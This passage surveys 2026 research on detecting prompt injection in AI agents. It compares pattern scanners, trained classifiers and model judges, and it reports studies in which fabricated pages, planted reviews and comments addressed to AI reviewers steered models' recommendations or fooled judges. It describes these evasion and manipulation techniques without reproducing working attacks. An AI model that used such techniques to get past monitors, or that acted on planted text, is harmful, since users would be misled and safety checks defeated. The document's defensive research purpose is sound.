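*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) tested 75 hand-written patterns on a set of 248 injections and 276 harmless texts. The patterns caught 14.1% of the injections, and 99.2% of the texts they flagged were injections (the precision). These two figures cannot both come from the set as described. Catching 14.1% of 248 injections means 35 correct flags, so precision would be 100% with no false alarms and about 97% with one. Still, both figures suggest that the scanner seldom raises false alarms and misses most attacks. The set covers four languages, which may have made the attacks harder for the patterns to catch, but about three quarters of the attacks in Corll's training data are in English, so language is unlikely to explain most of the misses.

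*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner that uses YARA rules to search tool descriptions. These descriptions tell an agent what a tool does and how to use it, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. The scanner caught 116 of 731 malicious sessions, or 16%. It missed some because the attacks were paraphrased, and the rules look for exact phrases from published attacks. It missed others because there was no suspicious text to find, since 52 of the 82 altered tools in the test behaved maliciously without any change to their descriptions. The paper also proposes a rival defence and supplies the test attacks, so the comparison warrants some caution.

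The pattern filter in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) did much better, catching 68.8% of injections in retrieved text. However, a language model wrote the test data, and Rai gives a stock override phrase as one example of how the attacks appear in it. A filter built from such phrases will do well on attacks that contain them.

Rai also built 120 pairs of texts that share one sentence word for word. The sentence is part of harmless documentation in one text and an attack in the other. An instruction to delete earlier output, for example, is normal in the manual for a disk utility but suspicious in a news story. The filter labelled both texts correctly in 21 of the 120 pairs (17.5%). A pattern that matched the shared sentence would have flagged both texts, so in those 21 pairs the filter must have matched some other phrase near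 the attack.

The highest score comes from *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which tested a mixed scanner on 50 business documents generated with a language model, 30 of them with paraphrased injections. The scanner relied heavily on regular expressions, along with a table of substitutions. It caught 22 of the 30 injections and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. It caught all six attempts to extract data, all six to change the model's role and all six to misuse tools, but only three of the six commands to override instructions and one of the six requests for the hidden prompt. Perhaps an attacker who wants data or a tool has to name it, whereas there are many ways to tell a model to disregard something. This is weak evidence because each group has only six cases, and even catching six out of six is compatible with a true detection rate of about 54%.

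| Test | Scanner | Attacks | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corll | 75 patterns | 248 injections in four languages | 14% |
| *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* | YARA rules | 731 sessions with malicious tools | 16% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 5 patterns | 9 templates in contracts | 22% |
| Rai | Pattern filter | Machine-written injections in retrieved text | 69% |
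| *Beyond Pattern Matching* | Patterns and a substitution table | 30 paraphrased injections | 73% |

Much of the spread comes from how each researcher chose the attacks and how closely the attacks' wording resembled the entries on the list. None of the tests sampled attacks from the live web, so the percentages don't estimate how many real injections a pattern scanner would stop. The tests also all measure how well scanners detect injections that are mostly orders of some kind, so the invented-test page and the wrong-certificate page would not count as attacks.

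### What patterns do well

Pattern scanners work best when the form of a text is itself suspicious. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes "tag" characters that a model can process but a person cannot see. There is almost no honest reason to write a sentence in them, so OpenRouter flags them whatever they spell. It exempts flag emoji such as those of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain tag characters.

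A program can also find or remove hidden text in a web page without interpreting it. Rai cites a web survey by Khodayari and colleagues in which roughly 70% of the injections were in code that browsers do not display. Heimann and colleagues recommend dealing with text hidden by formatting before the document reaches a scanner. But websites also hide text for good reasons, such as labeling buttons for screen readers, so the agent would lose some useful information if all hidden text were deleted.

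Patterns also work well against known campaigns. If someone pastes the same injection into thousands of pages, a developer who finds one copy can write a signature for the rest and deploy it the same day. Training a classifier on the new example would take longer, and the developer would have to check that the classifier hadn't got worse at something else.

A pattern scanner gives the same result every time it scans the same text, and the developer can look up which pattern matched. OpenRouter names the pattern in its logs, where users can mark a match as a false alarm. Corll adds that the first check on incoming text should not be able to follow instructions, because an attacker could try to manipulate a check that does. A model judge could in principle follow instructions in the text it is judging, which a regular expression cannot do.

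Pattern scanning takes very little compute. Corll's 75 patterns took less than a millisecond per text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 phrases because trained models would have been too expensive at that scale. None of the 11 classifiers that Heimann and colleagues tested on contracts beat the five regular expressions on both false alarms and attacks caught, so speed is still a reason to use patterns.

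## Tests of model-based classifiers

Besides pattern scanners, developers use three kinds of model to detect injections: small classifiers trained for the purpose, general language models prompted to act as judges, and classifiers that work from another model's internal calculations. Their results vary widely between tests, which a single benchmark score does not show.

### How the detectors work

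ProtectAI's DeBERTa detector and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 are small encoders, which are language models that convert text into numbers instead of writing a reply. Their developers fine-tuned them by taking a model with a general knowledge of language and training it further on labelled examples of injections and harmless text.

For each text, the encoder computes one number for the label "injection", a, and one for the label "harmless", b. A standard formula turns the pair into a probability:

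p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If a and b are equal, p is 0.5. Training adjusts the model so that p rises towards 1 on the injections and falls towards 0 on the harmless texts. The system then flags any text whose p reaches a threshold, which vendors often set at 0.5.

*RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents more robust, describes one way to connect such a detector to an agent. Prompt Guard 2 scores each new tool response separately, and the system replaces a flagged response with a notice that it has omitted the data. A false alarm therefore makes the agent lose the whole page, not just the suspicious sentence.

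A model judge needs no special training. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave general-purpose models the user's request and one tool response, and asked whether the response contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the answer. A developer can change what a judge looks for by editing this question, whereas an encoder needs new training data.

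The third kind of detector uses activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes a text. A small classifier called a probe learns which activations tend to accompany injections. Fomin, cited by Liu, trained probes on 18 datasets and found that they did worse on a dataset left out of training than ordinary test scores suggested. Another detector, AlignSentinel, uses a model's attention (how strongly it connects each token to the others) to separate instructions that fit the user's task from those that don't.

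### Training data

Liu tested fifteen detectors and two judges on the responses agents receive from their tools. The responses came from AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Liu first ran the tool calls without any attack, so the responses were certain to be harmless, then ran them again with published attacks planted in the data. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains instructions inserted into emails, tables and programming answers.

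A detector that flags everything catches every attack, so Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts in the same test. The table covers some of the detectors and gives the share of attacks each caught at that setting.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69% | 58% | 10% |
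| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 61% | 61% | 32% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 57% | 54% | 15% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55% | 78% | 8% |

A developer who chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which missed nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. Liu found a likely reason for the difference: PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 full BIPIA texts. The attacks in the BIPIA test were not among them, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document.

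PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool responses. PIGuard caught 52% of the responses carrying one of those 53 attacks and 56% of those carrying one of the other nine, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was of an unfamiliar kind. Horizon-Labs scored highest on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in its training data. That data does contain other injections planted in documents and tool responses.

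Liu's explanation is plausible, but it rests on an audit of the only two detectors whose developers published enough data, and the audit could find only exact copies. Liu also notes that the detection rates are upper limits, because attackers who adapt their text to a particular defence get past it more often.

### Length limits

Many of these encoders accept at most 512 tokens at once, which is a few hundred words of English. If the system cuts off the rest of a longer page, it never examines an instruction near the end. If it splits the page into chunks and flags the page whenever any chunk reaches the threshold, longer pages are more likely to cause false alarms. The contracts that Heimann and colleagues tested had a median length of 13 chunks. If each chunk had a 1% false positive rate and errors in different chunks were independent, a 13-chunk contract would have a 1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12% chance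 of a false alarm.

Surrounding text can also hide an attack that falls within the limit. Heimann and colleagues tested each of their attacks alone and then inside contracts. ProtectAI's older detector, v1, flagged three of the four attacks written like ordinary prompt injections when they stood alone, but flagged those three 2% of the time when they were in contracts.

### Thresholds that stay fixed

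In the single-author preprint *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested how detection thresholds set on one kind of text perform on others. The detectors were ProtectAI v2 and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on harmless standalone prompts, so that it would flag about 1% of them. The thresholds were 0.028 for ProtectAI, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard and 0.021 for the smaller one.

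Biswas kept those thresholds for all five test sets, which came from four public datasets. One set contains only harmless sentences and measures false alarms. The other four gave these false negative rates:

| Attacks | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 standalone injections | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 60 scam or misinformation instructions in documents | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
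| 150 other instructions in documents | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 396 jailbreak prompts | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The detectors did well on jailbreaks, which resemble the attacks their developers built them to catch. They did worst when instructions embedded in documents changed the form of the model's answer, such as by making it reply in code or in another language.

Biswas ran all the document attacks on two small open models with no other defence, to see whether the ones the detectors had missed would work. About 41% of the attacks worked on one model and 43% on the other. The missed attacks worked about as often as the ones the detectors had caught.

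Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack, by averaging 1 − p over the misses, where p is the detector's score. In every case with enough misses to measure, the average was between 0.99 and 1.00, meaning the detectors rated the attacks as almost certainly harmless. Biswas acknowledges that much of this follows from the method, since a miss is by definition a score below the threshold, and with a threshold of 0.004 the average must exceed 0.996. Biswas adds that the missed attacks had mean scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, well below the thresholds. A developer who sent borderline scores to a human reviewer would therefore catch few of these attacks.

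The document attacks all come from BIPIA, and Prompt Guard 2 also did badly on BIPIA in Liu's test. But it caught most of the attacks in Liu's two agent benchmarks, so Biswas's figures for documents don't measure how often it misses injections in general.

### Scams and misinformation

The scam and misinformation results are the most relevant to misleading text. The larger Prompt Guard missed 10% of the 30 misinformation attacks and 33% of the 30 scams. ProtectAI missed 80% of the misinformation attacks and 50% of the scams. The smaller Prompt Guard missed 90% of all 60 attacks combined.

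The larger Prompt Guard missed 22% of these attacks, but at the same threshold it flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents. When Biswas raised the threshold until the model flagged only 1% of those documents, its miss rate rose to 68%. ProtectAI's miss rate rose from 65% to 98%.

These attacks were also instructions. Biswas appended one to each document, and in the scam cases counted the attack as successful if the model's summary repeated a planted keyword or link. A detector that catches such a text may have recognised the instruction, the scam vocabulary or both. The test does not measure whether the detector would flag a document that stated something false but contained no instruction.

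### What the detectors respond to

Biswas ran another experiment to separate the effect of an instruction's wording from the effect of its position. Some instructions had harmful wording, while others were worded harmlessly but would still override the user's task. Biswas tested each one once by itself and once inside a document. The table gives the mean score in each case.

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
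|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A harmlessly worded instruction inside a document is still an indirect injection, but all three detectors gave it a score close to zero. Biswas concludes that they respond to harmful content more than to the presence of an instruction. The larger Prompt Guard fits this conclusion, since its scores rise with harmful wording and hardly change with position. ProtectAI fits it less well, because when the instructions appeared alone, it scored the harmlessly worded ones higher than the harmful ones.

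ProtectAI's main weakness was that it scored instructions much lower when they were surrounded by coherent text, as they would be on an ordinary web page. Biswas placed the same instructions in 600 characters of either a coherent document or meaningless padding. The mean score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. Both texts were the same length, so length cannot explain the difference.

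Heimann and colleagues found an even stronger response to wording. They built 504 sentences for contracts by varying one feature at a time, such as whom the sentence addressed and what it asked for. Starting a sentence with a stock override phrase raised the larger Prompt Guard's score by 0.90 on average. In Biswas's experiment, which used different texts, harmful wording raised the score by about 0.1 or less.

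The same 504 sentences included both hostile and harmless instructions to an AI reviewer. Ten of the eleven classifiers flagged the hostile instructions at most 14 percentage points more often than the harmless ones, and some flagged them less often. The difference was 28 points for the best classifier and 98 points for Claude Opus 4.8, prompted as a judge. A capable judge can therefore greatly narrow the function gap, while most of these small classifiers still depend on wording, much as a pattern scanner does.

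### A reassuring average

Developers sometimes check whether a detector's scores are calibrated, which means that about 20% of the texts with a score of 0.2 are attacks, about 70% of those with a score of 0.7, and so on. The usual measure sorts all the texts into bins by score. It compares the mean score in each bin with the actual share of attacks there, and averages the differences over all the texts:

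pooled calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean score in bin b − share of attacks in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of texts in the bin and N is the total. On the scam and misinformation test, the larger Prompt Guard had a pooled error of 0.062, which would seem good. Biswas also computed the error on the attacks alone, where the correct score is always 1, and got 0.907, which means the average score for an attack was about 0.09.

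The two figures differ so much because the test contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A useless detector that scored all 838 texts zero would have a pooled error of 60/838, or 0.072, hardly worse than Prompt Guard's. This detector would appear even better if attacks were rarer. With 60 attacks among 100,000 documents, its error would be 0.0006.

The attack-only figure has the opposite problem, because a detector that gave every text a score of 1 would have no error. It also makes Prompt Guard's scores look less useful than they were. A randomly chosen attack in this test had an 89% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless document, so the ranking was useful even though the scores were far too low to be read as probabilities.

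### Harmless text that resembles an attack

The best-known test of over-defence is NotInject, which *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced. Its designers listed the words that were much more frequent in a collection of injections than in a collection of ordinary requests. They removed unsuitable words, then had language models write harmless sentences containing the rest. NotInject has 339 of these sentences, in three groups of 113 with one, two or three trigger words per sentence, and any flag on them is a false alarm.

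At Biswas's thresholds, ProtectAI v2 flagged 46% of these sentences, while the larger Prompt Guard flagged 19% and the smaller one 13%. Those thresholds were far below the usual 0.5, so a developer using default settings would probably get fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

Newer models do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested safety classifiers that look for harmful requests in general. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while Granite's rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged nothing. A detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score, so NotInject is informative only alongside a test with real attacks. A newer benchmark, *PIDS-Bench* (2026), covers over-defence, disguised attacks and unfamiliar kinds of text.

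Trigger words are only one source of false alarms. The NotInject group designed PIGuard to reduce over-defence, but in Liu's test it gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had been updated. It flagged 30% of AgentDojo's harmless tool responses. Since one false alarm can stop a task, these false alarms would have blocked 60% of the tasks. ProtectAI v2 would have blocked 69%, although it flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web text and 1.2% of business emails. Both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of the tool responses.

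Formatting caused some of the false positives. AgentDojo returns data as labelled fields, and when Liu removed the labels from a similar set of responses, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20% to 7%. A developer could make that change without retraining anything. But PIGuard was still a poor detector for this kind of text, catching only 3% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

False alarms on contracts were even less predictable. In Heimann and colleagues' public collection, classifiers flagged anywhere from none to all of the ordinary contracts. ProtectAI v2 flagged 43% and its predecessor 2%, so a newer version is not necessarily better.

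### Model judges

Judges tend to raise fewer false alarms than the older encoders, but how many attacks they catch depends on the model and the prompt. Kao and colleagues gave six language models the installation files that most of LLM Guard's scanners had missed. They asked only whether each file was safe, and told the models to answer yes or no and explain why.

| Judge | Ordinary files flagged | Files with an instruction flagged | Files linking to one flagged |
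|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Three of the models flagged 80 to 90% of the files that contained an instruction. Kao and colleagues write that the judges failed to detect most of the injections, which is true of the other three models and of the linked files. The linked files may be an unfair test, because the judges may have received only the first file, which did not contain the instruction. In that case, the remedy would be to scan each linked file when the agent opens it.

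The models date from 2024 and 2025. Kao and colleagues describe the results from their short prompt as a lower bound on what judges can do, but they doubt that better prompts would solve the problem, because a stricter judge would also flag more of the ordinary installation files.

Claude Opus 4.8, a newer judge, did better, raising no false alarms on ordinary contracts in either of Heimann and colleagues' collections. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 2% of the ordinary contracts in one collection and 5% in the other. Haiku also flagged at least 80% of the contracts to which the researchers had added a harmless request that AI reviewers mention the contract's date. When Opus checked everything Haiku had flagged, those false alarms disappeared, and the pair still caught 90% of the hostile instructions.

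The threshold matters for judges too. Biswas tested an older and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge and set its threshold on standalone prompts, as before. It missed 47% of the scam and misinformation attacks and 81% of the other instructions in documents, while flagging only about 0.1% of the harmless documents. But its scores ranked attacks above harmless documents more than 90% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks with a modest increase in false alarms. Lowering the threshold would not have fixed ProtectAI v2, which often ranked harmless documents above the attacks.

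### When the text influences the judge

Biswas tested whether a judge would follow instructions in the text it assesses by adding the same kind of statement to about 210 attacks: a sentence claiming that the content was safe and instructing the judge how to answer. The judge then missed 31 attacks it had caught before and caught 10 it had missed, which raised its miss rate from 71% to 81%. The two encoders in the comparison flagged far more of the attacks with the sentence added, presumably because it resembled the injections in their training data.

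In March 2026, Cloudflare, which hosts programs for its customers, found scripts filled with comments (notes that have no effect when the program runs) assuring any AI reviewer that the script was legitimate. These comments mostly made claims and gave few orders, so they were close to an attack by content aimed at the judge.

Cloudflare (2026) then inserted similar comments into 100 scripts that it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, and had seven language models judge them. With 20 comments per script, one of the cheaper models detected 67% of the scripts, down from 90% without comments. The three most advanced models detected as many as before or slightly more. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models detected more scripts than they had without comments, apparently because so many assurances looked suspicious.

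Cloudflare puts more emphasis on a different comparison. Where comments made up less than 1% of a file, the models detected 53% of the scripts on average, against 67% of the originals. Script size may account for much of that drop, because a few comments are a tiny fraction of a large file, and the models detected only 18% of scripts over 3 megabytes even without added comments. The results for 20 comments are better evidence because they compare the same 100 scripts with and without the comments. They show that unsupported assurances can influence a judge, though in this test they strongly affected only one model.

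Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before a model judges a script, which works because comments don't affect what the program does. A product page has no equivalent text to remove, because its claims are the content the user wants. A judge deciding whether the invented-test page is reliable has to assess the claim about the laboratory, but that claim is also a reason to trust the page.

### The strongest detectors of 2026

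*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results on web pages. Perplexity, an AI search company, collected pages that its browser agent had visited and kept those with injections. The benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of pages, each with one page that has an injection and a copy without it. Most of the injections come from real websites, but the researchers rewrote the rest of each page to protect privacy.

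BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, was trained on 29,500 pairs of pages, each consisting of a page with an injection and a clean copy of the same page. It learned to label each page and to score the injected version higher than the clean one. This discourages the detector from relying on a page's subject or layout, which are the same in both versions.

On the remaining 9,175 pairs, BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 1.4% of the harmless pages in HTML form. The accuracy Chen and colleagues report implies that it caught about 98% of the injections. GPT-6 Astra, prompted as a judge, caught about 97% of the injections but flagged 14% of the harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% of the injections and flagged 4% of the harmless pages. When BrowseSafe-Guard received the same pages as Markdown, a simplified text format, it flagged 7.4% of the harmless ones.

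These results show that a small model trained on realistic pages can find injections with few false alarms, which addresses part of the criticism of earlier classifiers. However, the test pages came from the same collection as the training pages, an advantage PIGuard also had on BIPIA. The collection also started from pages that a classifier or one of 25 regular expressions had flagged. The benchmark therefore excludes injections that both missed, so the 98% may be too high for the web as a whole.

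Horizon-Labs, which performed best in Liu's agent tests, was much less reliable on contracts. It flagged 12 to 15% of ordinary contracts. It flagged 54% of contracts containing a legal-style attack that it could recognise in isolation, but also 38% of contracts with a harmless addition.

Detection also doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist an attack. Chen and colleagues found that some models flagged an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a user's task.

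### Claims without orders

Chen and colleagues define an injection as an instruction that attempts to redirect an agent from its task, and the other training sets use similar definitions, so the invented-test page would count as harmless. In the paired training, if a page with an injection also contained a false claim about a laboratory test, removing the injection would leave the claim in the clean copy, and the detector would learn to ignore the claim.

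Heimann and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, using three templates that made claims instead of giving orders. Two of the eleven classifiers flagged all three, but they also flagged nearly every other text. Of the other nine, only the original Prompt Guard flagged any of the claims, and it flagged just one. When that claim was placed inside contracts, Prompt Guard flagged it 2% of the time, the same rate as for harmless additions.

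The prompted Claude models detected some of these claims, and the cheaper Haiku detected more than Opus. They were asked about text planted to manipulate an automated reader, and a claim in a contract that there is nothing left to review might well look planted. A laboratory result on a product page is much less conspicuous, since honest sellers publish such results too.

The wrong-certificate page would be even harder to detect, because most of these detectors never receive the user's question. Liu's judges received the user's request, but their task was to decide whether the text was meant to cause an unwanted action. A page about chlorine isn't meant to cause any action, so "No" would be the correct answer even when the user has asked about lead.

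A detector could therefore score perfectly on every injection benchmark and still let both pages through. Training classifiers on false text instead would not remove the limit on text-only checks. The fake-news models that Verma audited also transferred poorly to other material.

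## Experiments with false claims instead of commands

Once the invented-test page passes a detector, it harms the user only if the AI system relies on its claim about the laboratory. In 2026, four research groups planted false claims in retrieved text and measured how often models turned them into advice. Another study compared false passages with ordinary ones from Wikipedia.

### Fabricated pages in real search results

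*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called SearchGEO. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web pages so that AI search tools will use them. The test's 44 questions, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes, are split evenly among health, finance, law and consumer software. For each question, the researchers made up a product or service for the attacker to promote.

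The agents used a search program that returned up to ten real Google results per search, all saved in advance. In the attack runs, the program replaced the top result or the top three with fabricated pages. GPT-5.4-mini wrote these pages, using the real results as a guide to depth and quality, and people then reviewed them. Each of 13 models answered each of the 44 questions seven times, once with clean results and once under each of six kinds of manipulation, for a total of 308 cases per model.

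GPT-5.4-mini also judged whether each answer recommended the attacker's product. A recommendation counted even if the answer added a caution, such as advice to see a doctor. The attack success rate here is the share of manipulated cases in which the answer recommended the product. After the researchers corrected one mistaken label, none of the 572 answers based on clean results recommended the product, so the fabricated pages must account for nearly all the successes.

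| Manipulation | Fabricated results | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions: orders to the AI in parts of the page that browsers don't display | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden facts: false evidence in the same places | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False summary: a claim in the search result's summary but not on the page | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority: a page that imitates an institution or expert | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
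| Agreeing pages: apparently independent sources of different types | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Pages citing one another: an authority, a review and a forum post | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Overall success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with an average of 13.4%. These figures include the three manipulations that hardly ever worked. Forged authority, agreeing pages and pages citing one another succeeded about 25% of the time on average. Pages citing one another succeeded in 66% of the consumer software cases but only 18% of the finance cases.

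A yes-or-no score misses some of the influence on answers. The judge also rated, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved from a correct reference answer towards the attacker's claim. Among the cases where pages citing one another did not lead to a recommendation, 15% of the answers still scored at least 0.3 higher than the same model's answer from clean results. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between answers, because the figure was 2.5% for hidden instructions, which had almost no effect.

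GPT-5.4-mini wrote the fabricated pages, judged the answers and was also one of the models tested. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with its judgments on every answer in a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's own cases, and rewriting some of the fabricated pages with Claude changed at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 results. Neither check covered the other 12 models. Still, it is fairly easy to tell whether an answer recommends a named product, so judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 0% to 31%.

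### Claims compared with commands

The hidden instructions and hidden facts in SearchGEO differed only in wording. The instructions succeeded in 2 of 572 cases and the facts in 14, but 8 of those 14 came from Gemini 3 Flash, so this is weak evidence that claims work better in general. The much higher success rate for forged authority is also inconclusive, because those claims were visible rather than hidden.

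Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, made a cleaner comparison between claims and directives. They asked two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours in real cities, and saved the pages the models' search tools found. They then edited one page to promote a real business and gave the model the saved pages again in the same order. Some edits were claims, such as a made-up editorial ranking, and others were directives telling the model how to rank the businesses. In each trial, they tested up to 20 versions of one kind of edit and recorded the best rank the business reached.

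Their measure, normalised rank gain, is

gain = (starting rank − best rank) / (L − 1)

where L is the number of places on the list. A business that is not on the list counts as having rank L + 1, and the score cannot go above 1 or below −1. On a list of five, a move from fifth place to third scores 2/4 = 0.5, and a move from fifth to first scores 1. A business that starts off the list and finishes second also scores (6 − 2)/4 = 1, so a perfect score doesn't always mean first place.

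| Place of the edit | Claims | Directives |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 0.958 (12 trials) | 0.208 (12 trials) |
| Link titles and image descriptions | 0.562 (8 trials) | 0.146 (12 trials) |
| Link titles and image descriptions, encoded | 0.500 (4 trials) | 0.375 (8 trials) |

In visible text, claims put the business first in 10 of 12 trials and directives did so in 2. One of the three kinds of directive promoted the business less directly, by telling the model not to recommend a rival, but the other two kinds still averaged only about 0.28. The business never came first in 160 runs with unedited pages.

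The 12 trials are not fully independent, because they test three kinds of edit on the same two questions and two models. Taking the best of up to 20 versions measures what a persistent attacker could achieve, not how often a single false claim works. In the study's 124 trials, the business reached first place 12 times with the first version and 62 times by the twentieth. When Caville and colleagues repeated the successful edits in new sessions, the business came first 94% of the time with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet.

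Sonnet sometimes described a directive as an embedded instruction and named the page that contained it, but neither model consistently recognised the false claims as manipulation. In one successful trial, Sonnet said that the business "markets itself as" top-rated when the business was second. When the business rose to first, Sonnet stated the invented figures as fact, so the user could no longer tell that the praise came from the business's own website.

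*Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller difference between claims and commands. The study tested ten travel services, including taxis and surf schools, with 50 questions each. The model read one page of reviews and listings, where a quarter of the reviews were fabricated to promote an invented company called LocalGems. An attack succeeded if the answer made LocalGems its main or only recommendation. Across four models, reviews that falsely reported a safety hazard at competing businesses succeeded in 60.4% of cases, and reviews containing injected commands succeeded in 66.0%. When the page had no fabricated reviews, LocalGems was the main or only recommendation in 0.7% of cases.

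The two studies used different commands, models and pages, and SIREN revised its edits after each failure, so their results don't contradict each other. Together, they show that a false claim can work about as well as a command, and sometimes much better.

False claims were also more likely than commands to get past two injection detectors. ProtectAI's detector passed all the false warnings and 54% of the reviews with commands. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, passed 78% of the false warnings and 16% of the reviews with commands. Zendel and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by its pass rate to estimate how often it would succeed with the detector in place.

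| Planted reviews | No detector | Behind ProtectAI | Behind Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False safety warnings | 60.4% | 60.4% | 47.1% |
| Injected commands | 66.0% | 35.7% | 10.6% |

By this estimate, the warnings were 1.7 to 4.4 times as effective as the commands. The estimate assumes that the commands a detector misses are as effective as the ones it catches. The researchers did not test this by rerunning the models on filtered pages. Lakera Guard also flagged 8% of genuine reviews, so it may have flagged some of the false warnings for reasons other than their falsehood.

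Each review gave a false warning and ended by recommending LocalGems. Some of the recommendations were in the imperative, but they addressed other travellers, not the AI system. Like Schlichtkrull's page offering free flights, the reviews work only if the model treats their claims as true.

Zendel and colleagues attribute the effect to safety training, which makes a model avoid options that might hurt someone. When the planted reviews accused competitors of ethical misconduct, they succeeded in only 8.2% of cases, close to the 6.8% for simple praise of LocalGems. But in a larger test of six models, reviews that compared the companies in detail without mentioning any hazard succeeded more often than the safety warnings on four. On Grok 4.3, the detailed comparisons succeeded in 74% of cases and the warnings in 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the clearest exception, at 9.3% for detailed comparisons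 and 22.5% for warnings. Concern about safety may explain why the warnings work, but other false claims can work just as well.

### Invented brands on genuine pages

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested smaller changes to real pages in a benchmark called FORGE. They collected ten search results for each of 225 shopping and leisure questions, mostly in Chinese. In the top three results, they replaced the most prominent brand with an invented one and left the rest of the text, the web address and the order of results unchanged.

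Across 12 models, the share of answers that named the invented brand ranged from 13.3 to 73.8% and averaged 42.7%. The brand was the first recommendation in 57% of the answers that named it. FORGE needs no model judge because a program searches each answer for the invented name. In 99% of the matches, the name was on the answer's list of recommendations, so the search rarely counted a warning as a recommendation. The invented names almost never appeared by chance, with 5 matches in 1,680 answers without search results and none in 275 answers based on the original pages.

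The models were most vulnerable on subjects where they had little stable knowledge of brands. The average rate was 82% for restaurants and other dining, compared with 23% for phones and computers. Someone choosing a phone may already know the main brands, so the errors were most common where users most need advice.

FORGE is close to the same-text case. The edited page differs from a genuine review only in the name, so the only available clue is that the brand is unfamiliar. A model that rejected brands for this reason would also reject honest new companies, so recommending the brand may be reasonable given only these pages. The benchmark therefore shows how much a recommendation depends on the pages' content, but a high score doesn't necessarily indicate poor reasoning.

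More reasoning did not help in the one direct test. When Luo and Chen switched off step-by-step reasoning in two models, the models recommended the invented brand less often, by 18 and 9 percentage points. Both models are small, so stronger reasoning models might behave differently.

### The number and position of false pages

Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash different numbers of false sources. One fabricated page recommending the product succeeded in 39% of cases, two agreeing pages in 55% and three in 77%. But adding a second or third copy of the same forged institutional page left the success rate about the same. The model apparently gave extra weight to sources that looked different from one another, even though the same attacker had supplied them all. The researchers tested only one model this way, so others may respond less strongly.

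In FORGE, attacks on all six models in that part of the test also succeeded more often as the number of edited pages rose. The most vulnerable models named the invented brand more than half the time when three of the ten results mentioned it.

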